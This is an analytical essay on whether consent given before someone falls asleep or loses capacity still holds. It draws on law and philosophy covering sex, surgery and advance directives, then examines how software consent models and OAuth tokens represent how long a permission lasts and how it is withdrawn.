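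People who were unconscious, or who can't remember, also struggle to say later what happened. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Rioux* (2025) concerned a woman who remembered little of an evening after drinking in a park. Five of the nine judges held that only the complainant can give direct evidence of her own consent. The accused can describe what he saw, but that is only indirect evidence of what was in her mind. If she has no memory of the act, courts have to rely almost entirely on indirect evidence, such as her condition before and afterwards.

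These problems might justify a less absolute rule. Fish pointed to the United Kingdom's Sexual Offences Act 2003, under which courts presume that a sleeping or unconscious person did not consent but let the accused rebut this with evidence. Canada's Parliament chose a stricter rule in 2018, when it amended the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) to require that consent be present when the sexual activity takes place and to specify that an unconscious person does not consent. Canadian courts can therefore no longer adopt Fish's reading of the older text, though the amendment doesn't affect his moral argument.

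### Promises about acts that need consent at the time

A person might try to settle the matter in advance by promising instead of consenting. In *Promises and Consent*, Heir discusses a case in which Sam promises to have sex with Joe if his football team wins, but no longer wants to when it does. Heir argues that Joe doesn't have permission, because a promise isn't consent. Similarly, a dinner guest who promised to stay until ten breaks her promise if she leaves at nine, but the host still may not lock her in.

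Hallie Liberto thinks Joe has a duty to reject Sam's promise to have sex with him, since accepting it would give him power over a decision that ought to be hers alone. Heir replies that the promise gives him much less power than that, because the natural way to understand it is "I promise to have sex, but only if I consent at the time". Liberto worries that this condition makes the promise pointless. Heir answers that the promise still rules out some excuses. If Sam would be happy to have sex but would equally enjoy celebrating with her friends, she can't cite the celebration as her reason for letting Joe down, though he would still need her actual consent.

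So people can't replace consent at the time with an earlier promise, however sincere. This doesn't show that earlier *consent* stops counting once someone is asleep, because Sam is awake and unwilling, while a sleeper who said yes hasn't said anything since. Heir cites Liberto's later book, *Green Light Ethics*, for the further claim that consent to sex must be ongoing and immediate, meaning given or confirmed just before the act.

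Heir also applies the argument to organ donation, so the meaning of "ongoing" matters. A kidney donor can confirm her decision on the morning of the operation, and the surgeon must send her home if she refuses. But she is unconscious when the surgeon removes the kidney. Her consent can then be "ongoing" only in the sense that she hasn't withdrawn it, or that she is still willing in the way a sleeping person can be, and both are true of a sleeping parent too.

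### Surgery

A patient can sign the consent form days before an operation, so the problem with K.D.'s consent can't be that it was given in advance. The anaesthetic matters more to what the consent covers, because a surgeon who finds something unexpected can't ask an unconscious patient and has to work from what the patient said earlier.

In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons discusses an illustration from the second Restatement of Torts, an American summary of the law on civil wrongs. A patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to say so, and the surgeon removes them while he is under the anaesthetic. According to the Restatement, the patient consented because he was in fact willing. Simons finds this troubling because doctors would have less incentive to obtain proper consent if a patient's unspoken wishes could protect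 them.

American courts sometimes excuse people who act on a sleeping or unconscious person without any consent, if they have no reason to think the person would have refused. Simons calls this hypothetical consent and distinguishes it from actual consent. Otherwise, a sleeping person would count as consenting to anything she would have agreed to if asked. The distinction seems right for surgery. A surgeon who finds an unexpected bleed can stop it without having discussed it, because the patient would obviously want that and can't wait, but would need actual consent to remove his tonsils if that could wait until he woke up.

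The case of the surgical patient therefore supports the persistence view, but only for what he agreed to. His consent to the operation on his nose lasts while he is under anaesthetic, but being unconscious doesn't entitle the surgeon to guess what else he would have agreed to.

### Advance directives

An advance directive is a document in which people say how they want others to treat them if they lose the capacity to make decisions. Many people use directives to refuse treatment, but some use them to give permission. Refusing treatment, unlike lending a car, doesn't change other people's duties. Heir accepts that people can arguably consent in advance to some acts, and cites the philosopher Tom Buller's work on research involving people with dementia. Such consent may have to last for years, and the person who gave it may never again be able to review it.

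The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He describes Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had written about. Margo could no longer follow the books she enjoyed holding, and she painted much the same picture again and again, but she seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and asks whether doctors should let her die if she now caught pneumonia.

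Dworkin thinks they should respect the document, and he begins his argument by dividing people's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are interests in enjoying things, such as a good meal or an afternoon of painting. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well as a whole by the person's own standards, such as being a good parent or dying in a way that fits how one has lived. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so the only ones she has ever had are her earlier ones.

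Dworkin also argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He rejects the explanation that we respect people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, on which an old document would be poor evidence of what is good for Margo now. People sometimes choose what they know to be bad for them, and we still think the choice is theirs. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so she has no present autonomy to set against the document. Her earlier decision stands because nobody capable of making a new one has replaced it. This applies the persistence view to the rest of a person's life.

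Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995. She doubts that most people think of their lives as wholes that a bad ending could spoil, since many take each day as it comes. She also points out that people may sign directives without knowing much about dementia. Someone who imagines it as constant misery may be refusing a life that would be quite pleasant. Margo may not even be the same person as the woman who signed, if personal identity depends on memory and other psychological connections. But Dresser is mainly concerned with Margo as she is now, conscious and enjoying her life, and thinks that doctors and the law should protect her current interests.

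Dresser's point about knowledge seems the strongest, because it applies even if Dworkin is right about autonomy. Nobody would let a surgeon rely on a consent form that the patient had signed without knowing what the operation involved. Someone could meet Dresser's objection by learning a good deal about dementia before signing an advance directive. Dworkin's argument would then be hard to reject for a patient in a permanent coma, who no longer enjoys anything. It is much less convincing for Margo. A sleeping parent has no present wishes about the car that conflict with the earlier "yes". Margo can't make a considered decision, but if she reaches for her paints and eats her lunch with pleasure, it is difficult to ignore what she wants now.

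### Why the cases differ

Several explanations for these differences seem plausible at first. The table shows what each one, applied alone, implies about whether earlier consent is enough. The top row gives the answers that an explanation should match.

| | Surgery | Sex while unconscious | Directive for dementia | Car loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer to be explained** | **Yes** | **No in Canada, disputed in ethics** | **Disputed** | **Yes** |
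| Earlier consent fails for acts on the body | No | No | No | Yes |
| It fails if the giver can't notice and stop the act | No | No | No | No |
| It fails if error or abuse is likely and serious | Yes, with safeguards | Usually no | Doubtful | Yes |
| It fails unless the act requires unconsciousness | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
| It fails if the giver won't wake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The difference between bodies and property can't explain why earlier consent is sometimes not enough for someone who is asleep. Few things intrude on a body more than surgery, yet surgeons rely on consent given before the patient is anaesthetised. Similarly, a parent who says "wake me when you get in" has agreed to a hand on the shoulder while asleep, and the teenager who wakes them at midnight does nothing wrong.

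Whether earlier consent is enough depends partly on how much difference being awake would have made. The inability to notice and stop what others do can't explain why consent is enough in some cases and not in others, because every sleeper has it. A parent awake on the sofa wouldn't know which way the teenager turned at the roundabout either, so sleep takes away little except the chance to ring her. A surgical patient who was awake would feel pain and could contribute little to the operation. During sex, however, people show each other what they want as they go along, and a general "yes" beforehand doesn't include all the small corrections they would have made. Someone who is unconscious can't make those corrections, which keep the act within the limits of the consent.

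One way to decide whether earlier consent is enough is to ask what the giver would lose if the other person had to wait. The patient would lose the operation, and the parent would lose the ability to lend the car overnight. Most couples would lose nothing that they can't have when both are awake, though Fish would say that some would. This is a better test than whether the act requires the giver to be unconscious. That test also explains why the surgeon may proceed and why most sexual partners should wait, but it would make the teenager wait until morning, because she doesn't need the parent to be asleep to take the car. It would also rule out acting on Margo's directive, since letting her die of pneumonia doesn't require her to be unconscious. And it gives an awkward answer about K.D., because unconsciousness was part of the practice that she and her partner had chosen.

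People can object once they wake up, and perhaps they can also approve. Chwang (2009) argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that people can consent to something after it has happened. On his account, the attitude that matters in consent is not minding, which means giving up any claim to compensation, and someone can adopt it the next morning as well as the night before. A person can be glad about the result without adopting this attitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, you can be glad and still ask him to pay for the bag.

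Critics object that a person may die before giving the expected approval, so whether the act was permissible would depend on luck. Chwang replies that luck can also undermine reliance on prior consent, as when someone tricks a surgeon into thinking that a patient agreed. This reply may save his theory, but it doesn't show that waking up explains why earlier consent is enough. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation still had the patient's consent. K.D. did wake up, so this explanation also can't distinguish her case from surgery. Her later statements contradicted each other, which shows how little a partner should rely on approval in the morning. Chwang counts the objection that his view would permit rape among the most serious.

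The risk of error or abuse explains these cases best. An operation takes place for an agreed medical purpose, in front of other staff, and leaves records that the patient can read. K.D. was alone with a man who had assaulted her before. A directive is usually in writing, which reduces the risk of abuse, but the person who wrote it may be badly wrong about what dementia will be like and will have no later chance to correct the mistake. That would explain why philosophers still disagree about Margo. If the teenager misunderstood the parent, the worst wrong to the parent is usually one night's unwanted use of the car, and the parent will probably find out.

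Risk alone doesn't explain when earlier consent is not enough, because surgery is risky too. We have to weigh the risk against what people who give consent would lose if nobody could rely on it later, as Dougherty does when he compares rules for revocation. The explanation then fits all four cases, but partly because it is flexible, so people who weigh the risks differently will get different answers from it. It also explains why the law can reasonably forbid something that isn't always wrong. If a couple have woken each other with a kiss for years, the risk is tiny and the one who wakes can object at once, so it is hard to believe that either wrongs the other. A legislature may still prefer a rule without exceptions, because judges can't easily tell that couple from one in which a frightened person says afterwards that she agreed.

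### What people count as valid consent

In *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent* (2022), Demaree-Cotton and Sommers report three studies of what people without legal or philosophical training think about capacity. The first covered consent to sex, medical procedures and police entering a home. It used examples in which some people lacked the capacity to decide autonomously and others had it but failed to use it.

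Participants were less likely to accept consent as valid when the person lacked decision-making capacity, but not when the person had that capacity and failed to use it. The second study found the same pattern with more specific incapacities, and participants accepted consent from capable people even when the decision was irrational and out of character. In the third study, these judgements affected what participants thought other people had a right or a duty to do, even when the act consented to was morally wrong.

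Most people would therefore say that a parent who says "take the car" without thinking has consented, provided that the parent was capable of thinking about it. This fits the philosophers' view that people may consent on a whim. It also suggests that the teenager needn't ask whether the parent decided wisely.

The three studies concern people's capacity when they give consent, and don't test whether valid consent lasts after the giver falls asleep. Participants who insist on capacity might require it only when the parent says yes at nine o'clock, or also when the teenager drives at ten. An experiment could distinguish these views by having the same capable person give the same consent in every version, and varying only whether that person is awake when the other one acts. Testing this for a car, an operation and a sexual act would also show whether people apply one rule to all three. A second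 version could add a trustworthy witness to the sexual case. The witness should make people more willing to accept acting on earlier consent if they object mainly because of the risk of error or abuse, but should make no difference if they think sex requires both people to be awake.

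## How has the rule been written into software agents?

Courts usually consider consent after someone has complained, when the drive or the operation is already over. A software agent has to work out beforehand whether it may act, so somebody has to write down what starts a permission and what ends it. Singh (2022) uses this difference in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* to argue that software agents need a representation of consent they can reason with. He describes a program that posts pictures for its user, Alice. Some show her friends, so the program ought to have their consent as well as hers.

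Singh thinks computing has mostly treated consent as a box to tick. A company discloses what data it collects and asks people to agree, and they do so because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. He proposes nine criteria for valid consent. For example, the giver must communicate it, act without coercion, and be mentally fit and attentive. Singh applies the attentiveness criterion to the act of granting consent, so a parent who was paying attention then still meets it while asleep. None of the nine criteria covers how long consent lasts or how it ends.

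### The parts of the model

Apeiron and colleagues cover how consent ends, building on Singh's earlier work on norms, which are rules that permit an action, forbid it or commit someone to it. The first of their four requirements is that consent takes an outward act, and they want revocation to take one too. Otherwise one party could change the consent without the other's knowledge, and then threaten the other for violating it.

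Each consent is a record with five parts:

⟨giver, receiver, agreed norms, stated goal, action⟩

The agreed norms normally include at least one authorisation and one commitment. The authorisation permits the receiver to perform an action on something that belongs to the giver, as long as this condition holds:

start condition ∧ ¬ expiry condition

The start condition must be true and the expiry condition must not be. The commitment binds the receiver, once they have performed the action, to bring about the goal they stated when they asked. Apeiron and colleagues include this commitment in order to encourage receivers to state what they want the thing for, and a giver who offers permission unasked can leave the commitment out. The parties may also agree on further norms. In one example, someone lends a friend a car for a few days to move house, but forbids the friend to park it outside the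 old house, which is in a dangerous neighbourhood.

The main example comes from the AI Incident Database. Facebook offered to suggest who was in users' photos, and allegedly stored biometric data from them without consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan a photo from when they upload it until they delete their account. Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. The authorisation covers only the scanning, so the background ban on storing biometric data still applies.

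A consent is always in one of seven states. It starts as *Negotiating*, and becomes *Active* if the parties agree on the norms or *Deferred* if they don't. An active consent can end in four ways:

- *Unrealised*: the expiry condition has come true and the receiver has not performed the action.
- *Violated*: someone has broken at least one of the norms.
- *Honoured*: the parties have fulfilled all the norms and the receiver has achieved the goal.
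- *Renegotiate*: one of the parties has withdrawn.

The 14-line monitoring algorithm goes through the active consents one at a time (lines 1 and 2). For each one, it looks up the authorisation and its expiry condition (lines 3 and 4) and provisionally leaves the state as Active (line 5). It then tests for the four endings in the order just given (lines 6 to 13), stopping at the first test that succeeds. Line 14 stores the result and updates the norms to match. The tests use a description of the world at that moment, in which every statement, such as "the user has deleted the account", is either true or false.

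### The parent's evening

Suppose the teenager asks for the car to fetch her brother from the station. At 20:00 the parent says yes, once she has done the washing-up, and only until midnight. In the terms of the model, the agreement looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Giver and receiver | The parent and the teenager |
| Action | Making the trip in the parent's car |
| Start condition | She has done the washing-up |
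| Expiry condition | It is midnight or later |
| Stated goal | Her brother is home |
| Commitment | If she makes the trip, her brother gets home |

The evening then goes as follows, with the algorithm running after each event.

| Time | Event | What becomes true | State of the consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | The parent agrees | Nothing that the tests use | Active |
| 20:40 | She finishes the washing-up | The start condition | Active |
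| 22:30 | The parent falls asleep | **Nothing that the tests use** | **Active** |
| 22:45 | She sets off | Nothing yet | Active |
| 23:30 | She gets home with her brother | She has made the trip, and he is home | Honoured |
| 00:00 | Midnight | The expiry condition | Already ended |

At 22:31, with the parent asleep, all four tests fail. It isn't midnight, she hasn't broken any of the norms, her brother isn't home and nobody has said the permission is withdrawn. The tests would have failed for the same reasons at 22:29. A programmer could add "the parent is asleep" to the description of the world, but the results would stay the same because no condition or norm in the agreement mentions it.

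This result isn't evidence for the persistence view, because Apeiron and colleagues built the program on the assumption that consent lasts until one of the tests succeeds. The same algorithm would end the permission at 22:30 if the parent had made the expiry condition "it is midnight or I am asleep". So the model can also represent the stricter rule that a permission holds only while the giver is awake, but the parties have to agree to that rule.

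Now suppose that at 22:15 the parent remembers the scraped gatepost and calls upstairs, "Stay in, please." The statement that the parent has withdrawn becomes true, so the test for withdrawal succeeds, while those for expiry, violation and success fail. The algorithm removes the authorisation, which doesn't return when the parent falls asleep at 22:30. Apeiron and colleagues also provide a procedure for receivers to run before they act, which looks up who owns a resource and whether the owner has authorised the action. If the teenager followed it at 22:45, she would have to ask the parent.

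If the parent has the same thought but doesn't voice it, the description doesn't change and the consent stays active. A silent change of mind therefore doesn't withdraw consent in the model, just as it doesn't on the communicative account. Apeiron and colleagues call their foundation the hybrid view and cite Goodin for it, although Goodin rejects that label for his own account.

The permission can also expire unused. If the brother misses the last train and stays with a friend, she won't have made the trip by midnight. The test for expiry then succeeds, and the consent ends as Unrealised without anyone having revoked it or done anything wrong.

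### A drive in progress

The model does not represent an action that is under way, such as a drive that has started but not finished. Each action has an effect that becomes true only after the receiver has performed it. Suppose the teenager sets off at 23:45 and gets home at 00:15. At midnight the expiry condition is true and she hasn't finished the trip, so the algorithm records the permission as unused while she is on the road. Because it monitors only active consents, it then doesn't detect that she came home late.

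A programmer could instead choose the effect "she has taken the car", which becomes true as soon as she leaves. But in the model a receiver has violated a commitment whenever the effect is true and the goal isn't. If the algorithm ran at 22:46, before her brother was home, it would mark the consent as Violated. Adding a deadline to the commitment would be easy and would solve this. Still, the model is weakest at representing the drive itself, which is awkward because the sleeping parent example is about whether permission holds during the drive.

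The outcome can also depend on how often the algorithm runs. Suppose the parent wakes and withdraws consent by text at 23:20, the teenager brings her brother home at 23:30, and the next run is at 23:35. The algorithm tests for success before it tests for withdrawal, so the consent ends as Honoured. If the algorithm had run at 23:21, the consent would have ended as Renegotiate. Recording when each event happened would avoid this, but the tests use only what is true when the algorithm runs.

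### Time and changes in the world

Under the temporality requirement, consent lasts "regardless of the passage of time" until someone changes or revokes it. Time limits are compatible with this because the model treats them as part of the agreed terms. The parent's permission ends at midnight because the parties chose midnight as the expiry condition, not because of the hours spent in the Active state. Apeiron and colleagues don't give an example of consent expiring at a set time, because the expiry conditions in their cases concern the deletion of an account, which somebody has to do.

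One of those examples shows how easily an expiry condition can go wrong. After hackers take over a user's account, the user tells Facebook that it may delete the account. The printed formula, probably by mistake, makes this permission expire if the account has *not* been deleted, so the permission would lapse as soon as the user gave it.

A parent using this model can also forget to set an expiry condition, which leaves the permission with no time limit. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a way for robots to track consent in which every consent has a start and an end time. Each consent also lists where the robot may act and which actions the giver has excluded, and the receiver can't pass the permission on unless the giver has allowed it. A fixed end time protects a forgetful parent, but it makes "take the car whenever you need it" harder to express.

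The monitoring algorithm does not check whether a change in the world has prevented the drive, although Apeiron and colleagues mention such changes when they explain the sleeping parent's case. If the car's battery goes flat at ten o'clock, the consent rightly stays active until midnight, when it ends as Unrealised.

Selling the car doesn't end the consent in the monitoring algorithm either. But before acting, a receiver runs a procedure that would find that the car now belongs to the buyer, who hasn't authorised anything, and would direct the teenager to the buyer. This answer is right, but it comes from looking up the owner, not from a rule about how long consent lasts.

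The model handles unwritten assumptions much worse. If the teenager has had three beers, the parent's consent stays active unless the agreement mentions drink. Apeiron and colleagues consider it an advantage that parties answer only for norms they have stated, because nobody can verify a private thought. But the assumption that she would be sober wasn't private, since the parent and the teenager both made it. An old family rule against drinking and driving might not help, because when norms conflict the model gives priority to the newer one, which here is tonight's authorisation.

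Apeiron (2025) raises a similar problem in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, a short paper on her doctoral research. An AI agent lends one person's car to another on strict conditions, which the borrower then doesn't meet because of extenuating circumstances. She asks how the agent should adapt its reasoning, and leaves this as a question for her research.

Programs can at least detect changes in written terms. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a record of one AI agent accepting another's terms of use on a person's behalf. The record can be valid until a fixed date or until the terms change, and one of its seven possible states is "Stale". This is a modest form of the renewal view, in which a particular event triggers the need for renewal. It works because the agent that offers the service publishes each new version of its terms, so it would not detect an unpublished change,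 such as the roads freezing after the parent gave permission.

### When keeping or breaking the terms ends the permission

In the model, a consent ends once the parties have fulfilled the norms and the receiver has achieved the goal. This works for the trip to the station, because the brother and the car get home together. But if the teenager borrows the car to go to a party and gives her goal as being there, her permission ends when she arrives, and she has no permission to drive home. She should have given her goal as getting there and back, though few people would think to say that.

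A standing permission is harder to represent. If the parent says "take the car whenever you need it" and the teenager's goal is to get to work, the first journey to work ends the consent. The parent could offer the permission unasked and leave out the goal, but it is unclear whether the first journey would still end it, because Apeiron and colleagues define when someone has violated an authorisation but not when an authorisation on its own counts as fulfilled. A designer could add a rule that creates a new one-off consent each time the teenager needs the car. That rule would then be the real standing permission, and the model would need to represent how the parent can revoke it.

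Breaking any of the norms also ends the whole consent. If the friend who is moving house parks outside the old house for one night, the loan of the car ends, even if half the furniture is still there. In ordinary life, the owner would have grounds to complain and could decide whether to take the car back. The teenager who borrowed the car to visit her aunt and drove to the coast likewise exceeded her permission without losing it.

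Under Kadaboina's rule, an AI agent that disputes a clause in another agent's terms loses permission to use the services that clause governs but can go on using the rest. He wanted to prevent a single objection from halting a long task. His rule covers only disputed clauses, but a consent model could treat breaches the same way.

The commitment creates a different problem, because someone with an ordinary permission doesn't have to use it or finish what they started. If the teenager drives halfway to the station, feels ill and comes home without her brother, under the model this would probably be a violation, since she has used the car and hasn't achieved the goal. That seems too strict for a family car, though it might be reasonable to hold a company to the purpose for which it asked for someone's data.

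### What counts as saying yes or no

The algorithm that creates a consent makes it active whenever the negotiation succeeds. Apeiron and colleagues deliberately leave the form of the negotiation open, and they don't include Singh's tests of whether the giver is mentally fit, attentive and free from coercion. A program that accepted any "yes" or "no" would therefore count a "yes" mumbled by a sleeping parent as consent and a "no" from a dream as a withdrawal. To avoid this, the component that turns speech into an agreement or a withdrawal has to check that the speaker is awake.

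Either party can withdraw in the model, and the algorithm treats them as agreeing until one of them states a withdrawal. This requires much less than the explanation by Apeiron and colleagues that both must agree about the consent "at all times" until it ends. Read literally, that would bring back the view that the parent has to stay willing throughout the drive. Letting receivers withdraw makes sense if they have made a commitment and want to be released from it, but it is odd for the permission. If the teenager says at nine that she can't be bothered to go and changes her mind at ten, she would have to ask again, though most parents would think she still had the car for the night.

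In the model, a withdrawal takes effect when it becomes true in the description of the world, which both parties apparently share. The model therefore has only one moment of withdrawal and leaves out the problem of the unread text, which is sent before it is read. Apeiron and colleagues wanted revocation to be outward so that both parties would know about it, but a text can be outward and still go unread. To cover this case, they would need to make the withdrawal true only when it has reached the teenager, or when she could reasonably have found it.

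When a task involves several programs, it can be difficult even to identify all those that need to be told consent has ended. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that if one AI agent has passed a task on to others and the user revokes consent partway through, the revocation may not reach all of them cleanly. A central record could then show that consent had ended while an agent further down the chain was still acting on it.

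### Withdrawing consent to the use of data

Once the teenager returns the car, she can no longer use it, but a company that has collected someone's location data still has that data after the person withdraws consent. Someone therefore has to decide whether the withdrawal covers data already collected. *Consent Verification Monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by separating the collection of data from later access to it.

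They define two kinds of withdrawal. After a non-retroactive withdrawal, the company may not collect more data but may keep using what it collected while the consent was in force. After a retroactive withdrawal, it may not use the old data either. Consent also comes in two kinds. Non-retroactive consent covers only data that the company collects from then on, while retroactive consent covers earlier data too. Each kind of consent can stay in force or be withdrawn in either way, which makes six scenarios.

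The word "retroactive" is a little misleading, because a withdrawal on Friday doesn't make the company's use of the data on Wednesday unauthorised. As Robol and colleagues explain, a change in consent affects only what is authorised in the future. This avoids the problem with backdating, where an innocent drive became wrongful because the teenager later read a text.

Retroactive withdrawal is also weaker than deletion, since the data may stay in the company's database and become usable again if the person later gives retroactive consent. Robol and colleagues read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as allowing companies to keep using data they collected before a non-retroactive withdrawal. This is their own interpretation, and it fits poorly with their statement elsewhere in the article that companies must quickly stop processing a person's data and block access to it when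 the person withdraws consent.

People can give overlapping consents, and Robol and colleagues work through an example in five steps:

1. A person lets a company collect their real-time location for advertising. The company records a driving route.
2. The person separately consents to the collection of driving routes, and the company records another.
3. The person withdraws the general consent non-retroactively. The company may no longer collect walking routes, but may still collect driving routes.
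4. The company records one more driving route.
5. The person withdraws the consent for driving routes retroactively. The company may not collect any more of them or use the one from step 4.

The company may still use the route from step 1, because the general consent covered it and the person's withdrawal of that consent was not retroactive. This follows from the definitions, but it might surprise someone who thinks they have withdrawn everything. The same could happen with the car if the teenager has had a standing permission since March and also gets a "yes" for tonight. If the parent takes back tonight's "yes", this logic leaves the standing permission in force, but a parent who says "no, you can't have the car tonight" plainly means that the teenager can't take it tonight under either permission. A program needs to check which permissions the person means to withdraw.

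Companies also change what their words refer to. In another example, a company has consent to collect "location", meaning location from the mobile phone network, and later starts collecting it through Bluetooth as well. Robol and colleagues keep the old consent tied to the old meaning, so the company needs new consent for Bluetooth. This seems right for cars too. If a teenager is told in March that she can take "the car", and the family replaces its hatchback with a sports car in September, she should ask before driving the new one.

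Robol and colleagues also adopt the persistence view, treating consent as a period that begins when it is granted and ends when it is withdrawn. But they write their rules in description logic, a formal language in which missing information counts as unknown, not false, so the lack of a recorded withdrawal doesn't prove that there wasn't one. In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, every statement is either true or false, and a withdrawal that isn't in the description of the world is treated as not having happened.

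When the teenager's phone is off, the status of her permission is better described as "unknown", because she can't see whether the parent has texted. She still has to either drive on or stop, and a program in her position also needs a rule for what to do when it doesn't know. Under the persistence view, the rule is to keep relying on the last answer. That is sensible for the car, but a designer could choose the opposite default for actions that are hard to undo.

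### What has been tested

Robol and colleagues simulated one person's consent history on a laptop, assuming that an app collects and uses data every day, its maker updates the software every week, and the privacy policy changes every 90 days. They concluded that their checks could scale to live monitoring. Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, to verify, among other rules, that no agent uses a service without a recorded consent. These tests help show whether the rules work as software, but a rule could pass them and still differ from what people mean when they give permission.

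Apeiron and colleagues support their model with nine worked cases, all variations on the Facebook example. The two main limitations they name are that they haven't built the model into a real system or studied how people respond to it. Apeiron plans a user study comparing the model's outcomes with the outcomes people expect, and simulations in which some agents use the model and others use existing representations of consent. Her publications page at Utrecht University, *A.S. (Anastasia) Apeiron*, lists no paper on consent after the two from 2025.

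A master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, has since tested the model in simulations of agents that share resources. It gives the agents three personas and varies how sensitive they are to consent. It also examines whether large language models can reason with the model, and its abstract reports that they can but gives no figures. Simulations can show what happens when agents follow the model's rules, but finding out whether the parent and the teenager would accept those rules requires asking people like them.

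## How long do permissions given to software last, and how are they withdrawn?

People already give software permissions that it uses while they sleep. Someone may let a scheduling program add meetings to her calendar, go to bed, and find in the morning that it booked two overnight. Under nearly all permission systems, the program's permission would have lasted all night. The systems differ much more in what ends a permission and how soon a withdrawal takes effect.

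### Access while the user is away

Many of these permissions use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without handing over the password. The program opens a browser window, where the service that holds the account shows a consent screen listing what the program would be allowed to do. If the user agrees, the service issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a token as a string of characters that represents the permission. The program sends an access token each time it reads or changes the calendar. Access tokens often expire within an hour, so the program may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

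As a rough comparison, suppose the family car is parked behind an automatic barrier, and the parent tells the car park attendant that the teenager may take it. The attendant gives the teenager a membership card. Each time she shows the card, she gets a pass that opens the barrier for the next hour. She can keep collecting passes while the parent sleeps, until the parent tells the attendant to stop issuing them.

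Each new pass relies on the parent's original "yes" and doesn't renew it. Watson (2026), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a draft standard, explains that refresh tokens likewise neither grant nor renew authorization, and only let a program get new access tokens within an authorization that already exists. A program with one-hour tokens can therefore collect 24 of them a day on the strength of one click. Watson adds that users may choose to put a time limit on the authorization itself. OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire, as an earlier version of the draft, IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), points out. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes technical standards for the internet.)

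OpenID Connect, which adds user sign-in to OAuth, has a separate option for programs that work in the user's absence. *Add scope for offline access*, a proposal for this option, describes a system in which access tokens last for an hour or until the user's sign-in session ends, whichever comes first. Refresh tokens last as long as the session, and logging out revokes both. But a program can request "offline access", which gives it a refresh token that doesn't depend on the session.

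Users can therefore choose between two kinds of permission. An ordinary token resembles permission that holds only while the parent is awake and able to object, while offline access resembles a loan of the car for the night. The stricter rule is the default. Transmit Security, a company that sells sign-in software, tells developers that offline access requires the user's consent. This default suits software better than cars, because a parent who lends the car "tonight" has obviously thought about the night, but someone who connects a program to her calendar at lunchtime may not have.

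Some jobs need offline access. The documentation for Keycloak, a widely used sign-in program, gives the example of a nightly backup (quoted in the forum thread *Refresh_token and offline_access scope*). AI agents can get this kind of access too. Many connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, which uses OAuth for authorization. The protocol's *OIDC refresh token guidance* covers how they should request refresh tokens.

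"Offline access" is a poor description of all this. A user might reasonably think it means she can see her calendar without an internet connection. If the consent screen showed her only those two words, the maker has weak evidence that she agreed to let the program work overnight, and this is the kind of evidence that matters on Dougherty's account.

### Signing out and revoking

Signing out ends a program's access in some systems but not in others. In the system that *Add scope for offline access* describes, it does so unless the program has offline access. Google's tools for software developers work differently. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the browser session only starts the authorization process. Once a program has its refresh token, it keeps its access even if the session times out or the user signs out.

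Signing out is usually more like going to bed than like saying no, because the user isn't addressing the program. But some people sign out to stop the program. They have visibly acted to revoke its permission, but the service doesn't treat signing out as a revocation. A service could avoid this misunderstanding by asking users, when they sign out, whether connected programs should keep their access.

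To be sure of ending a program's access to a Google account, the user has to remove the program in the account settings. According to Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*, this invalidates all the associated tokens at once. Nango, whose software connects programs to services like Google's, also lists ways a program can lose access without the user meaning to withdraw it. If the program has access to Gmail, resetting the password revokes its refresh token. A user can have at most 100 live refresh tokens for one program, and when a new one exceeds the limit, Google silently invalidates the oldest. In such cases the program has to ask for permission again, even if the user still wants it to have access.

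Programs can also give a permission back. Lodderstedt and colleagues set out a standard request that a program can send when it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has uninstalled the program. This prevents permissions from staying active without the user's knowledge. But the program has to send the request, so a user who distrusts it needs to go to the service herself.

### The delay after a withdrawal

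Even a clear withdrawal can take time to work. In the car park, the barrier reads only the time printed on the pass. If the parent wakes and rings the attendant, the attendant will issue no more passes, but the barrier will still open for the one the teenager already has.

Some access tokens work in the same way. Lodderstedt and colleagues call them self-contained, because the server that holds the calendar can check them without contacting the issuer. Suppose such a token lasts an hour:

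| Time | Event | Can the program use the calendar? |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The issuer gives the program a token | Yes |
| 22:10 | The user withdraws her permission | **Yes** |
| 22:59 | The program copies her appointments | **Yes** |
| 23:00 | The token expires and the issuer refuses to replace it | No |

A program that receives a one-hour access token can keep its access for fifty minutes after the user withdraws permission, if she does so ten minutes after the token is issued. If a program always has a current one-hour token and users revoke permission at random moments, access continues for an average of half an hour after revocation. The standard requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell designers to take the resulting delay into account.

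The withdrawal has reached the issuer but not the calendar's server, like the text the teenager hadn't read. A company that runs both servers has less excuse than she did, because it has received the withdrawal and chose a design that doesn't act on it immediately. A fifty-minute delay also matters more with software than with a car, because a program can copy years of appointments in seconds.

Designers can shorten the delay in several ways, each with a cost:

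- **Asking the issuer every time.** Some tokens contain only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps, so the calendar's server has to look up the record whenever a program shows one. A withdrawal can then take effect at the next request. But a program that checks the calendar every ten seconds causes 360 extra enquiries an hour, and the calendar may become unavailable to it whenever the issuer's server fails.
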